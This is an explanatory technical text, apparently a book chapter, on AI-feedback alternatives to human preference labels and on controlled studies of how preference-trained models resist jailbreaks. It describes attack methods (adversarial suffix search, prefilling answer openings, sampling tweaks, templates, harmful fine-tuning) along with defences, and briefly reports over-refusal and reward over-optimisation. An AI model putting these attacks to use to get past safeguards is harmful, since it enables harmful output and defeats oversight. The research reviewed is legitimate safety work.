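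A lab may not know the exact balance of human and machine work in its own data either. 虎嗅网 reports claims that some vendors sell machine-written data with an expert's endorsement. Mercor says it spends three times as much on running AI models as on salaries, though "salaries" probably covers only its own staff and not its contractors.

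## Replacing human judgements with machine-made ones

A reward model can learn from comparisons made by people or by machines. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model picks the better answer and the rest of RLHF stays the same. Anthropic introduced the method in 2022 but didn't measure the effect of changing the judge alone. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google measured this effect in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024). They trained some models on people's choices and others on a model's choices, then had people compare the results.

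### How to ask a model for a preference

The labeller was the largest version of PaLM 2, a family of Google language models from 2023. Its prompt contained instructions like those for a human annotator, the source text, two candidate answers, and a closing line such as "Preferred Response=". The researchers took the model's probabilities for "1" and "2" as the next token and rescaled them to add up to one. A 60% to 40% split records a weak preference, which a person's simple choice between two answers can't do.

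The reward model can learn from these percentages directly. If p is the labeller's probability for answer A, the loss is

loss = −p × log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − p) × log σ(r(B) − r(A))

When p is 1, this is the usual loss, which keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens. When p is 0.6, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.41, where σ gives 60%, so training stops pushing the scores of a close pair apart once they reach that gap.

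Models acting as judges can favor a response because of its position. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, the largest PaLM 2 chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. The smallest version did so in 56% of pairs, nearly always the second. The researchers reduced this bias by asking about every pair in both orders and averaging the results, which doubles the number of queries.

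The Google researchers also had the model explain its view before choosing, which usually helped. With the best prompts, it agreed with people on 78% of summary pairs, 69% of helpfulness pairs and 72% of harmlessness pairs. People in OpenAI's summarisation project had agreed with one another 73–77% of the time, but the Google test kept only those summary pairs on which the original labeller had been confident, and these are probably easier. Agreement on summaries fell to 74% with a smaller PaLM 2 and to 63% with the smallest.

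### How the trained models compared

For the main experiment, the researchers trained the smallest PaLM 2 on existing collections of comparisons, OpenAI's for summaries and Anthropic's for dialogue. One version used the original human labels and the other used labels from the largest PaLM 2. Three people then rated the answers in each of about 2,000 test cases.

| Result | Human labels | Machine labels |
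|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Same, adjusted for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Replies judged harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

On summaries and helpfulness, the differences are within the noise, and people liked the two versions equally in direct comparisons. The machine-labelled reward models nevertheless predicted people's choices less accurately, at 74% against 79% on summaries and 68% against 76% on helpfulness. Part of that gap is expected, because the test choices came from the same pool of people who had labelled the training data for the human-labelled models. Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy is an imperfect guide to how useful it will be in training.

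The twelve-point lead on harmlessness is statistically significant, but the comparison was with a single set of noisy human labels, which Anthropic collected from crowdworkers in 2022. Raters also judged only whether each reply was harmful, so a curt refusal would pass. The test conversations came from the same collection as the training data, and nobody attacked the finished models. The result supports using machine labels for ordinary harmlessness training, but it can't show that such labels make a model harder to jailbreak.

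Lee and colleagues also tried removing the reward model. During reinforcement learning, they had a small labeller score each new answer from 1 to 10 and used the probability-weighted average of its scores as the reward. If the labeller gives 7 and 8 a probability of one half each, the score is 7.5. People preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time, compared with 68% when the same labeller instead supplied comparisons for a reward model.

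Because the labeller scores the current policy's answers and needs no refitting, this method avoids the staleness that led Anthropic to collect new comparisons every week. The policy can still learn to exploit the labeller's errors. The developer also has to run the labeller on every answer during training, instead of once on each pair beforehand, so the researchers used the smallest PaLM 2 model.

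### The price of a comparison

Lee and colleagues estimated the cost of one comparison of Reddit summaries using September 2023 prices. Google Cloud's annotation service charged about $0.11 for every 50 words a person read, and the post and its two summaries averaged 304 words. For machine labelling, they used GPT-4's prices of $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens. Each pair needed two queries, each with 830 input tokens and a 61-token explanation as output.

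- Person: 304 / 50 × $0.11 = $0.67
- Model: 2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 = $0.06

The largest collection of human comparisons whose size is public is the 1,418,091 used for Llama 2-Chat. They averaged 798.5 tokens, or about 600 words. At the same rate of $0.11 per 50 words, each human judgement would cost 600 / 50 × $0.11 = $1.32, and the whole collection would cost roughly $1.9 million.

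If 304 words make about 405 tokens, the remaining 425 or so of the 830 input tokens in Google's example were instructions. Adding 425 tokens of instructions to each Llama 2 comparison brings the input to about 1,224 tokens and the price to $0.08 per comparison. Machine judgements for all 1,418,091 comparisons would then cost about $115,000, a sixteenth of the price of human judgements.

The human estimate is probably too low. Meta's average includes the conversation and only one of the two answers, and the annotators also wrote the prompts. Reading 600 words at 240 words a minute takes two and a half minutes, so $1.32 is equivalent to about $32 an hour, with no time allowed for writing or thinking. A specialist paid $60 an hour who spends five minutes on each comparison would cost $5 per comparison, or $7.1 million for the collection.

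Lee and colleagues note that their figures omit the training of annotators, the higher cost of experts and the work of setting up the machine labeller. Neither the human nor the machine price covers writing prompts, generating the candidate answers or discarding bad batches. At the same prices, 2,000 tokens of reasoning per query would raise the machine's cost from $0.06 to $0.29.

Still, one vendor estimated that each leading lab spends a billion dollars a year on human data, and $1.9 million is about 0.2% of that. For a lab with that budget, the money saved on labels may matter less than the time saved. A model can label a new batch as soon as the policy has generated it, while the lab has to book human labelers weeks ahead.

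### Constitutional AI, step by step

Anthropic's original method replaced human labels only for harmlessness. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wrote 16 short principles for each of its two stages and called the set a constitution. One principle asks for the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The training went as follows:

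1. A model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful answered prompts from red teaming, often harmfully.
2. The researchers asked the same model to criticise its answer according to a principle and then rewrite it. They did this four times for each prompt, picking a principle at random each time.
3. They fine-tuned a language model on the rewritten answers, together with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.
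4. This model wrote two new answers to each red-teaming prompt, and another model chose the better one according to a randomly picked principle.
5. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and on people's helpfulness comparisons, then ran reinforcement learning as in RLHF.

In one published example, a user asks for help with shoplifting and the model's first answer gives practical advice. The first rewrite advises against theft and suggests food banks and assistance programmes. Later rounds change little, and the model's fourth criticism is that the reply is too intense for young children, although nobody had mentioned children. Bai and colleagues found that such inaccurate criticisms were common, but the rewrites were generally less harmful. For large models, asking for a rewrite without any criticism worked nearly as well.

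The second stage used 182,831 machine-made comparisons for harmlessness, about four times as many as Anthropic's red-teaming workers had supplied for its earlier assistant. People still wrote 42,496 of the red-teaming prompts, and a model generated the rest by imitating examples. People made all 135,296 helpfulness comparisons.

Crowdworkers found the constitutional models less harmful than the model trained on human harmlessness labels, at a given level of helpfulness. The comparison wasn't quite fair to the human labels, because Anthropic had told these crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful explanation to an evasive refusal when both were harmless. The workers who labelled the older data had no such instruction and had favoured evasive responses. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from clearer guidance on refusals. Anthropic could also have given that guidance to human labellers,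 but writing it into a principle was much quicker than collecting the labels again.

Models trained for too long still over-optimised for the reward, becoming harsh towards users or adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to red-teaming prompts. Labels from a model that reasoned before choosing were overconfident, with probabilities close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues limited these probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, which kept the reward model's scores closer together and made the policy's answers less extreme.

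### When the rules change

Human labels can also go out of date when the developer changes its mind about what the model should do. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument from OpenAI's experience. For users at risk of self-harm, some annotators favoured replies that gave an American hotline number, which does not help people elsewhere. Correcting a preference like this means relabelling old comparisons or buying new ones.

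Mu and colleagues instead broke the desired behaviour into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "criticises the user" or "provides some of what the user asked for". A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The developers' rules specify which combinations are best for each kind of request, and a weighted sum of the probabilities joins the ordinary reward:

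total reward = r(x, y) + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Here r is the score from a reward model trained on human helpfulness comparisons, each φ is one of the grader's estimates, and each w is a weight. To set the weights, the researchers had a model write good and bad answers to each prompt and minimised this loss over pairs of them:

loss = max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

R is the total reward. Suppose a request calls for a refusal, but the helpfulness model scores a compliant answer 2.0 and a polite refusal 0.5. If the rules subtract 2 for forbidden content and add 2 for a polite refusal, the totals become 0 and 2.5. The refusal now leads by more than 1, so the loss is zero and the weights need no further change.

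Each type of response has only about 20 weights, so fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. Humans labelled 518 answers, which the researchers used to refine the grader's prompts. For the comparison model, experienced annotators rated four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts, roughly fifty times as many answers.

The researchers then judged the finished models' answers without knowing which model had written them. The combined score, called F1, is an average that gives equal weight to avoiding forbidden content and answering safe requests.

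| Training | Answers without forbidden content | Safe requests answered | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Rule-based rewards have the best combined score, but the ranking depends heavily on weighting unsafe answers and false refusals equally. Under that weighting, even the model with no safety data beats the one with human safety labels. A developer who minds unsafe answers more than false refusals could reasonably choose the human-labelled model. The evaluation was also small, with only 70 prompts that called for a firm refusal. In a larger test on 790 unsafe prompts from real users, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard flagged 4.8% of the rule-based model's answers and 1.2% of the human-labelled model's.

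The first version of the human-labelled model refused every safe request in the test set. Only a third of the safe prompts in its training data came with a refusal marked as a bad answer, so the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful replies. The annotators had followed their instructions, which didn't require such examples, and the researchers discovered the problem only after reinforcement learning. They fixed it by manually adding refusals as bad answers. With rule-based rewards, the grader would have penalised each needless refusal as soon as the policy produced one.

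Mu and colleagues also tested the case that motivated the method by adding the rules to a reward model trained on outdated safety data. The resulting policy was safer and less prone to false refusals. But the method needs a capable grader. The largest grader judged the statements correctly 94% of the time on average, and the next size down only 75%. The method also suits behaviour that one can describe in simple statements, which is easier for refusals than for essay quality.

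### Sending only the hard cases to people

A developer can combine human and machine labels by paying people to label only the pairs the machine is likely to get wrong. Lee and colleagues had found no benefit from simply pooling the two kinds of label for summaries. In *RLTHF*, a method from Microsoft and the University of California, Los Angeles, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) choose much more carefully which pairs people judge.

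GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, first labels every pair of answers, and the researchers train a reward model on its choices. They then subtract the reward model's score for the rejected answer in each pair from its score for the chosen one. A large positive gap means the label fits the pattern in the rest of the data, while a gap near or below zero suggests a hard case or a mistake. People label a batch of these doubtful pairs, except for those with the most negative gaps, whose labels the method reverses. The next reward model trains on the machine labels that look most reliable and on the human labels, which are repeated several times so that the machine labels don't outweigh them. The cycle then starts again.

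The researchers tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons (HH-RLHF) and on the Reddit summaries (TL;DR). The first two rows below show how often the labels or reward model matched human choices. The other rows show how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as judge, preferred the trained policy's answers to those of a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

| Result | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
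|---|---|---|
| Agreement, GPT-4o alone | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Agreement, with 6–7% of the human labels | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Policy wins, machine labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Policy wins, 6–7% human labels at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Policy wins, 6–7% human labels on hard cases | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Policy wins, all human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The choice of pairs clearly matters, since the same number of human labels on random pairs helped much less. When Xu and colleagues ran five rounds without any human input, agreement stayed at about 75% on both datasets, so that input matters too. The small lead over fully human labels is less certain, because the judge was a model. The 89.6% also looks high compared with the 67–74% that Anthropic's reward model achieved on its workers' comparisons, so the test pairs or labels were probably cleaner than the originals.

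If the savings carried over to a collection the size of Llama 2-Chat's, labeling every pair by machine would cost about $115,000, and having people label 7% of the pairs would add about $131,000. The total of $246,000 is 13% of the estimate for using only human labels. The real saving would be smaller, because people would be labeling the hard pairs, which take longer than average.

### Errors that a model and its judge share

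Lee and colleagues warn that a machine labeller may pass its biases on to the policy, and reinforcement learning may then amplify them. They would keep carefully trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment. Human labellers have biases too, as the American hotline number and the crowdworkers' liking for broken links show, so bias isn't by itself a reason to prefer people.

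An important difference between human and machine judges is how their errors combine. If eleven people each judge a pair wrongly 30% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 8% of the time. Asking one model eleven times doesn't help if it makes the same mistake each time. When Lee and colleagues averaged their AI labeller's judgements over 16 separately generated explanations, its agreement with people fell from 78% to between 73% and 76%. Using several models might help to the extent that they make different mistakes, but many models learned from similar text.

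Shared errors are hardest to notice when a model also does the testing. OpenAI's automatic safety tests used the same kind of grader as its training, and Mu and colleagues acknowledge that the errors could be correlated. To address this, they also used new prompts, outside classifiers and the human evaluation. Xu and colleagues' method can also miss shared errors. If GPT-4o confidently makes the same mistake throughout a dataset, the reward model learns it as normal, and those pairs are never flagged for human review. As a safeguard, the researchers have people check a sample of the apparently easy pairs, fewer than one in a thousand. They found no serious misalignment, though such a small sample could miss a mistake confined to one subject.

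Bai and colleagues raise the more general worry that developers who need less human feedback may release models that people have hardly observed. Needing less feedback also means that fewer people have to read disturbing material, which Anthropic counts as an advantage in *Claude's Constitution*, a page introducing an earlier set of principles. The Kenyan labellers' accounts of their work for OpenAI show why that matters. A reasonable compromise is to use machines for most of the labelling and people for independent tests, since testing needs far fewer judgements than training.

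### Human feedback in 2026

Anthropic has published the fullest recent description of how a leading lab uses written principles in training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the company uses the document at several stages of training. Claude uses it to write training data, including example conversations, answers that fit the document's values, and rankings of possible answers. These rankings serve the same purpose as the comparisons crowdworkers made in 2022.

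The earlier constitution was a list of separate principles. The new one mostly explains reasons, because Anthropic thinks models apply reasons better than bare rules in situations nobody foresaw. Askell and colleagues give the example of a rule to always recommend professional help when a user discusses emotions. A model trained to follow this rule even when doing so doesn't help the user might learn more generally to protect itself rather than serve people.

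This is nearly the opposite of OpenAI's rule-based rewards, in which each statement had to be simple enough for a grader to check. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify, and make it harder to manipulate a model into behaving badly. They therefore keep a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on serious help with a biological attack. For everything else, a judge has to interpret a long document, and two competent judges may disagree about what it requires.

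Training a model on the document doesn't guarantee that the model endorses it. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was its first model to criticise being required to obey the absolute prohibitions even when it considers them unethical. Askell and colleagues say their training methods remain "imperfect and imprecise", so a model's behaviour may not match the text.

People also still write the rules. The constitution has two lead authors, and Anthropic thanks dozens of employees and 17 outside commenters, among them a Catholic bishop and a law professor. Several Claude models commented on drafts and supplied some first-draft text. Writing a constitution takes far less labour than making a million comparisons, and outsiders can read and dispute the result. Nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of private labels, as Bai and colleagues pointed out in 2022. But a constitution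 also concentrates influence, since one sentence in it can affect far more of a model's training than any single crowdworker's choice.

Anthropic also still uses human labelling. The 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model, has a section on crowd workers in its chapter on training.

Developers have also replaced some human judgements with rewards from programs that check a model's output, as in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. These programs can't measure whether a refusal is tactful or a summary leaves out what matters, so developers still need human or machine preferences for those judgements.

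RLHF therefore remains the foundation more for its procedure than for its human comparisons, which now appear to be one of several sources of judgement that developers use. Two of the main alternatives also began with human comparisons. Constitutional AI started from a model that RLHF had made helpful, and OpenAI added its rules to a reward model trained on people's choices.

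## Controlled tests of preference-trained models against adversarial prompts

Comparing released models can't isolate how much preference training contributes to their resistance to adversarial prompts, because the models also differ in size, data, system prompts and filters. Comparing models whose training differs in known ways, and measuring how that training changed their next-word probabilities, is more informative.

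### Two ways for safety training to fail

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes the usual explanation for jailbreaks, which has two causes. One, called competing objectives, arises because developers train the same model to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and penalise it for refusing harmless instructions. An attacker can combine a harmful request with an instruction that looks harmless but is hard to follow while refusing. Training strongly favours following that instruction, so the model sometimes complies with the harmful request.

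The other cause is mismatched generalisation. A model learns languages, formats and subjects from an enormous body of text, but its safety training covers far fewer kinds of input. It can therefore understand a request in a form it was never trained to refuse. Adding more safety examples of the kinds already covered does little to fix this.

The success rates in *Jailbroken* are out of date because they describe models from 2023. Researchers still use its explanation of why safeguards fail, though *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent hypothesis and says that these failures are still not well understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends the explanation with the hypothesis that a model can resist attacks individually but fail when they are combined, because its training never covered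 the combination.

Both causes also affect models that learned to refuse by imitating example answers, so only a test can show whether preference training makes models more resistant to adversarial prompts.

### Preference training compared with imitation

*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) is the largest such comparison. It started with 13 open models. Six had received safety training by RLHF or direct preference optimisation: two sizes of Llama 2-Chat, two of Google's Gemma, and two versions of Starling, which was trained with AI feedback. The other seven, including Vicuna and Koala, had not.

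The researchers also fine-tuned their own models from the Llama 2 base model, using only imitation. They trained one on Llama 2-Chat's answers to ordinary conversations, another on a general instruction set with 2,000 safety examples added, and a third on answers that a base model had written under a short list of guidelines.

Most of these models looked safe when not attacked. An earlier version of the study, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), reports the share of harmful answers, averaged over five sets of harmful requests.

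| Model | Safety training | Harmful answers, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Preferences | 0.0% |
| Starling 7B (beta) | Preferences | 1.0% |
| Imitation of Llama 2-Chat | Imitation | 0.2% |
| 2,000 safety examples | Imitation | 2.1% |
| Answers written from guidelines | Imitation | 4.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | Imitation | 12.0% |
| Koala 7B | Imitation | 20.4% |

The attack used a program with full access to a model's parameters to search for a string of text that would make the model comply when added to a harmful request. The researchers ran three searches per target, each using the same 25 requests and lasting up to 24 hours. They used Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, to identify harmful answers. The reported figure is the rate of harmful answers with the string minus the rate without it.

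After 100 steps of searching, the increase was at least 40 percentage points on the imitation-trained models and zero on Llama 2-Chat 7B and Starling. Even full-length searches on Llama 2-Chat 13B gave an average increase of only 4 points. Strings found on other models hardly ever worked on the six preference-trained ones. Strings that worked on the imitation-trained models also worked on requests not used in the search, including ones for hate speech. Meade and colleagues concluded that preference-trained models are extremely hard to jailbreak, even when the search targets them directly.

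The average of 4 points makes Llama 2-Chat 13B look somewhat safer than it was, because an attacker would use only the string from the most successful search. Two of the three searches drew no harmful answers, so the third must have succeeded on 12% of the requests, or 3 of the 25.

The most instructive case is the imitation of Llama 2-Chat, which started from the same base model and refused plain requests almost as reliably as the original. The search still broke it within the first few steps, so training a model to copy another's refusals evidently doesn't give it the same resistance to attack. The system prompt doesn't explain the difference, because the researchers trained the imitation with Meta's prompt too.

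But preference training isn't the only possible explanation. Meta had trained the original on far more data, including adversarial prompts, and had red-teamed it extensively. The imitation was trained only on ordinary conversations. The two models therefore differ in the amount and kind of data as well as in the training method, as do most of the other pairs in the study.

### Changing only the method

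Meade and colleagues ran one comparison that avoids this problem. They trained two copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data, one by imitation and the other by direct preference optimisation. The search broke both copies equally fast and had similar average success on them. The researchers suspect that the model was too small, or the data too scarce, for preference training to work properly. They may be right, but preference training showed no benefit in the study's only pair of models that differ in method alone.

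Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) ran a second test of this sort in *Mission Impossible*. They took a public model that had already had supervised fine-tuning and applied direct preference optimisation with a public set of comparisons. They then compared both versions on two collections of harmful requests, first asking plainly and then using ten kinds of attack.

On HarmBench, a standard collection for jailbreak research, the attacks' average success rate fell only from 44.5% to 42.0%, and five of the ten attacks became slightly more successful. On 100 requests from AdvBench, an older collection, the average fell from 40.1% to 28.4%. In this test, preference training followed imitation training rather than replacing it, so the second version had also seen more data. Developers normally train in this order, so the test is realistic, but it doesn't completely isolate the effect of preference training.

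In these two tests, preference training reduced successful attacks by between 0% and 29%, far less than the gap between Llama 2-Chat and its imitation. Much of Llama 2-Chat's resistance therefore probably came from the content and amount of Meta's training data. A developer who applies RLHF to ordinary comparisons shouldn't expect the same protection.

The 2025 study also provides little evidence about other kinds of attack. The researchers tried two more automated methods, one that needs no access to the model's parameters and one that produces fluent text. However, they developed those attacks on Vicuna and only tested whether they transferred, without aiming either directly at a preference-trained model. They also didn't test attackers who reword a request by hand or who control how the model's answer begins. Controlling the start of the answer turned out to matter a great deal.

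### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Llama 2-Chat 7B was one of the models that had seemed hard to break. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that its safety depended largely on how its answers started. They tested it on 330 harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. In 96.1% of cases, the model opened with one of two stock refusal phrases.

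To find out how much those openings contribute, the researchers tested base models, which have had no safety training. The Llama 2 base model answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers made its answers start with a short refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. The rate for Gemma's base model fell from 85.4% to as little as 1.0%. People rarely refuse a request and then carry it out, so a model trained only to predict text will usually keep refusing once its answer starts with a refusal. Safety training can therefore make a model refuse by changing the first few words of its answers, while leaving the rest of its behaviour almost unchanged.

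Qi and colleagues then measured whether it does. They took harmful answers to the same requests, written by a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5, and fed them token by token to a chat model and its base model. At each position k they compared the two models' probabilities for the next token, using the KL divergence:

D(k) = Σ π(t | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) × log[π(t | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) / π_base(t | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁)]

Here x is the request, y₁…yₖ₋₁ is the part of the harmful answer already given, and the sum runs over every possible next token t. If, at the first position, the chat model assigns a probability of 99% to a refusing word and 1% to a complying word, while the base model assigns them 30% and 70%, the divergence is 1.14. If both models assign 90% and 10% to the same two words at the twentieth position, the divergence there is zero, and safety training has not changed how the answer continues.

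For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Such a model is unlikely to begin a harmful answer but fairly likely to finish one it has begun. For example, if the opening has a probability of 0.1% and the rest has a probability of 90% given that opening, the whole answer has a probability of 0.09%. An attacker who can get the model past the opening would then get the rest of the answer 90% of the time.

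The way RLHF works helps explain this, because the reward model scores only answers that the policy writes. Once the policy has learned to start with a refusal, it almost never produces the beginning of a harmful answer, so it is almost never penalised for continuing one. Supervised fine-tuning has the same gap, because people writing example answers don't begin with dangerous instructions and then switch to a refusal, and more comparisons of the usual kind wouldn't fill it.

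### Training a model to recover

The proposed remedy is to create the missing examples artificially. Each one contains a harmful request, the first part of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. Qi and colleagues made 256 of these and used them to fine-tune Llama 2-Chat 7B further. Half the time the model saw no harmful opening, and otherwise it saw between 1 and 100 tokens of one. They mixed in ordinary instructions with the model's own earlier answers, so that it wouldn't forget how to be useful. The loss was

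loss = −0.2 × log π(refusal | harmful request, opening) − 0.8 × log π(earlier answer | ordinary request)

The table gives attack success rates before and after this training. The attacks fall into three classes: supplying the start of the model's answer, searching automatically for a string to add to the request, and varying the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words.

| Attack | Before | After |
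|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of the answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated search, the 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Automated search, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied settings, the 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied settings, another set of requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The improvement is large for so few examples, and the model lost little usefulness. On a general test of helpfulness, its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Automated search still succeeded almost one time in five, perhaps because it can find ways around a refusal that don't rely on the opening. The researchers chose these three classes of attack because shallow refusals explained them, so the results don't show how well the remedy would work against other attacks, such as a long conversation that gradually leads up to a harmful request.

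Shallow refusals are also easy to remove for anyone who can retrain the model. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the original Llama 2-Chat on 100 harmful examples, six updates raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the probabilities of the first few tokens changed the most. They therefore tried a training objective that holds the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values and lets later ones move more freely. With this objective, a full run on the harmful examples left the rate at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning, and the model could still learn harmless tasks about as well as usual. The objective could protect a company that fine-tunes models on its customers' behalf, but not a model like Llama 2 once people have downloaded it, because they can choose their own objective.

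### Why harmful answers stay within reach

Su and colleagues argue on statistical grounds that no amount of ordinary preference training makes a model entirely safe. They divide a prompt into a concept, which is the information requested, and a query, which is the wording around it. An attacker keeps the concept and changes the query. The argument rests on three assumptions:

- The concept alone determines which answers are possible. The query changes only how likely each one is.
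- Safety training makes harmful answers less likely but doesn't remove them from the set of possible answers.
- By changing the query, an attacker can shift the model's probabilities by up to a fixed distance, ε, towards harmful answers.

The attacker has succeeded when the harmful answers' combined probability reaches a threshold, p. If p is 1%, the attacker needs about 100 tries on average to get one. Su and colleagues then show that the chance that a suitable query exists is at least

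1 − γ × (1 − Φ(a))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution, which turns a into a number between 0 and 1. The value of a rises with ε and with the share of possible answers that are harmful. If models were spread evenly over all possible ways of dividing probability among the answers, a fraction of at most 1 − Φ(a) would be safe and out of the attacker's reach. Training makes models at most γ times as concentrated in that safe region as they would be under an even spread.

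If Φ(a) is 0.99, at most 1% of evenly spread models are in the safe region, out of an attack's reach. If training makes models five times as likely to be in that region, an attack exists with a probability of at least 95%. If it makes them a hundred times as likely, the lower bound falls to zero, which guarantees nothing. Safety training is meant to move models into this region, so the result is weaker than the theorem's title, "Jailbreak is unavoidable", suggests. It shows that jailbreaks are unavoidable if training hasn't moved models far enough into the safe region, but the paper doesn't measure how far real training moves them.

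The KL penalty limits how far RLHF can suppress harmful answers. The best policy under the penalty only reweights the starting model's answers, by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, so any answer that was possible at the start remains possible. If the starting model complies with a harmful request 80% of the time and refuses 20%, and refusing earns 5 more points of reward, the best policy at β = 1 still complies 2.6% of the time. A smaller β would reduce this further, but it would also weaken the restraint that keeps the policy from over-optimising.

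Su and colleagues change the model's point of comparison instead. For harmful prompts only, they calculate the penalty from the probabilities the starting model gives when a safety instruction precedes the prompt:

total reward = r(x, y) − β × log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x with a safety instruction)]

They call this E-RLHF because it expands the set of safe answers. If the instruction reduces the starting model's compliance from 80% to 10%, the best policy in the example complies 0.07% of the time instead of 2.6%. The change needs no extra training time. Meta similarly used a safety instruction to produce better training answers for Llama 2-Chat, but in E-RLHF the instruction affects only the penalty.

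The researchers tested the idea with direct preference optimisation. Average attack success fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on HarmBench and from 28.4% to 20.9% on AdvBench, while the score on a general helpfulness test fell slightly, from 6.8 to 6.6. The method requires identifying the harmful prompts in the training data first, which the researchers did with GPT-3.5. Adding the instruction to every prompt made safety worse. The change reduced attack success on HarmBench more than preference training alone had, but more than a third of attempts there still succeeded.

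### What a refusal can hide

A language model gives every possible text some probability, so a harmful answer is always possible, and the useful measure is how likely it is. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) estimated this probability for four open models, using 100 harmful requests. The first test took each model's single most likely answer to each request, and the attack success rate was 0% for all four models.

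They then followed the alternatives, keeping at most the two most likely next tokens at each of eight steps, which gives up to 256 possible openings per request. They used another model to identify the harmful openings and added up the probabilities of those openings. The total was 0.002 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.004 for two sizes of Qwen2.5, and 0.211 for Mistral 7B. If these figures applied equally to every request, an attacker who asked ten times would succeed 91% of the time against Mistral and 2% of the time against Llama.

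The researchers also put the requests into 18 known jailbreak templates and added up the probabilities again, using the most effective template for each request. Llama's figure rose to 0.144, Mistral's to 0.782 and the two Qwen models' to about 0.91. The Qwen models had looked about fifty times safer than Mistral on plain requests, but they were more vulnerable to the jailbreak templates.

The method looks at only the first eight tokens of an answer, so it can miss an answer that turns harmful later or count one that would have turned back into a refusal. To check the method, the researchers drew 100 full answers for each of 540 combinations of request and template. Combinations with higher estimates tended to produce more harmful answers, with rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The study doesn't compare training methods, so its results don't explain why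 Mistral differs. They do show that a 0% success rate from one answer per request is weak evidence of resistance, however the model was trained.

### Ten models and thirteen attacks

In *SoK*, a survey published in May 2026, Xu, Hu and colleagues ran 13 attacks against ten models released between 2023 and 2025. The table gives the attacks' average success rate against the eight models whose developers had disclosed something about their safety training. "Guardrails" refers to additional protections around the model.

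| Model | Disclosed safety training | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Reasoning about safety rules before answering, guardrails | 16.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | RLHF, guardrails | 23.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Supervised fine-tuning, RLHF, guardrails | 23.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | 35.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation, guardrails | 41.6% |
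| Qwen2.5 7B | Reinforcement learning | 56.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Reinforcement learning for safety | 61.6% |
| Mistral 7B | System prompt only | 61.9% |

Models trained with some form of reinforcement learning appear near both the top and the bottom of the table. DeepSeek-V3 did no better than a Mistral model that relied on a system prompt. Preference training is therefore a weak predictor of how well a model resists attack. The three most resistant models also had guardrails, which outsiders can't switch off to test the effect of training alone.

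Xu and colleagues describe newer models as much more robust than older ones. They hypothesize that the improvement comes from models reasoning about safety before they answer, extensive red teaming, and layers of protection. One counterexample in the survey is Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model that averaged 61.8%, only slightly above the 59.2% of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model tested.

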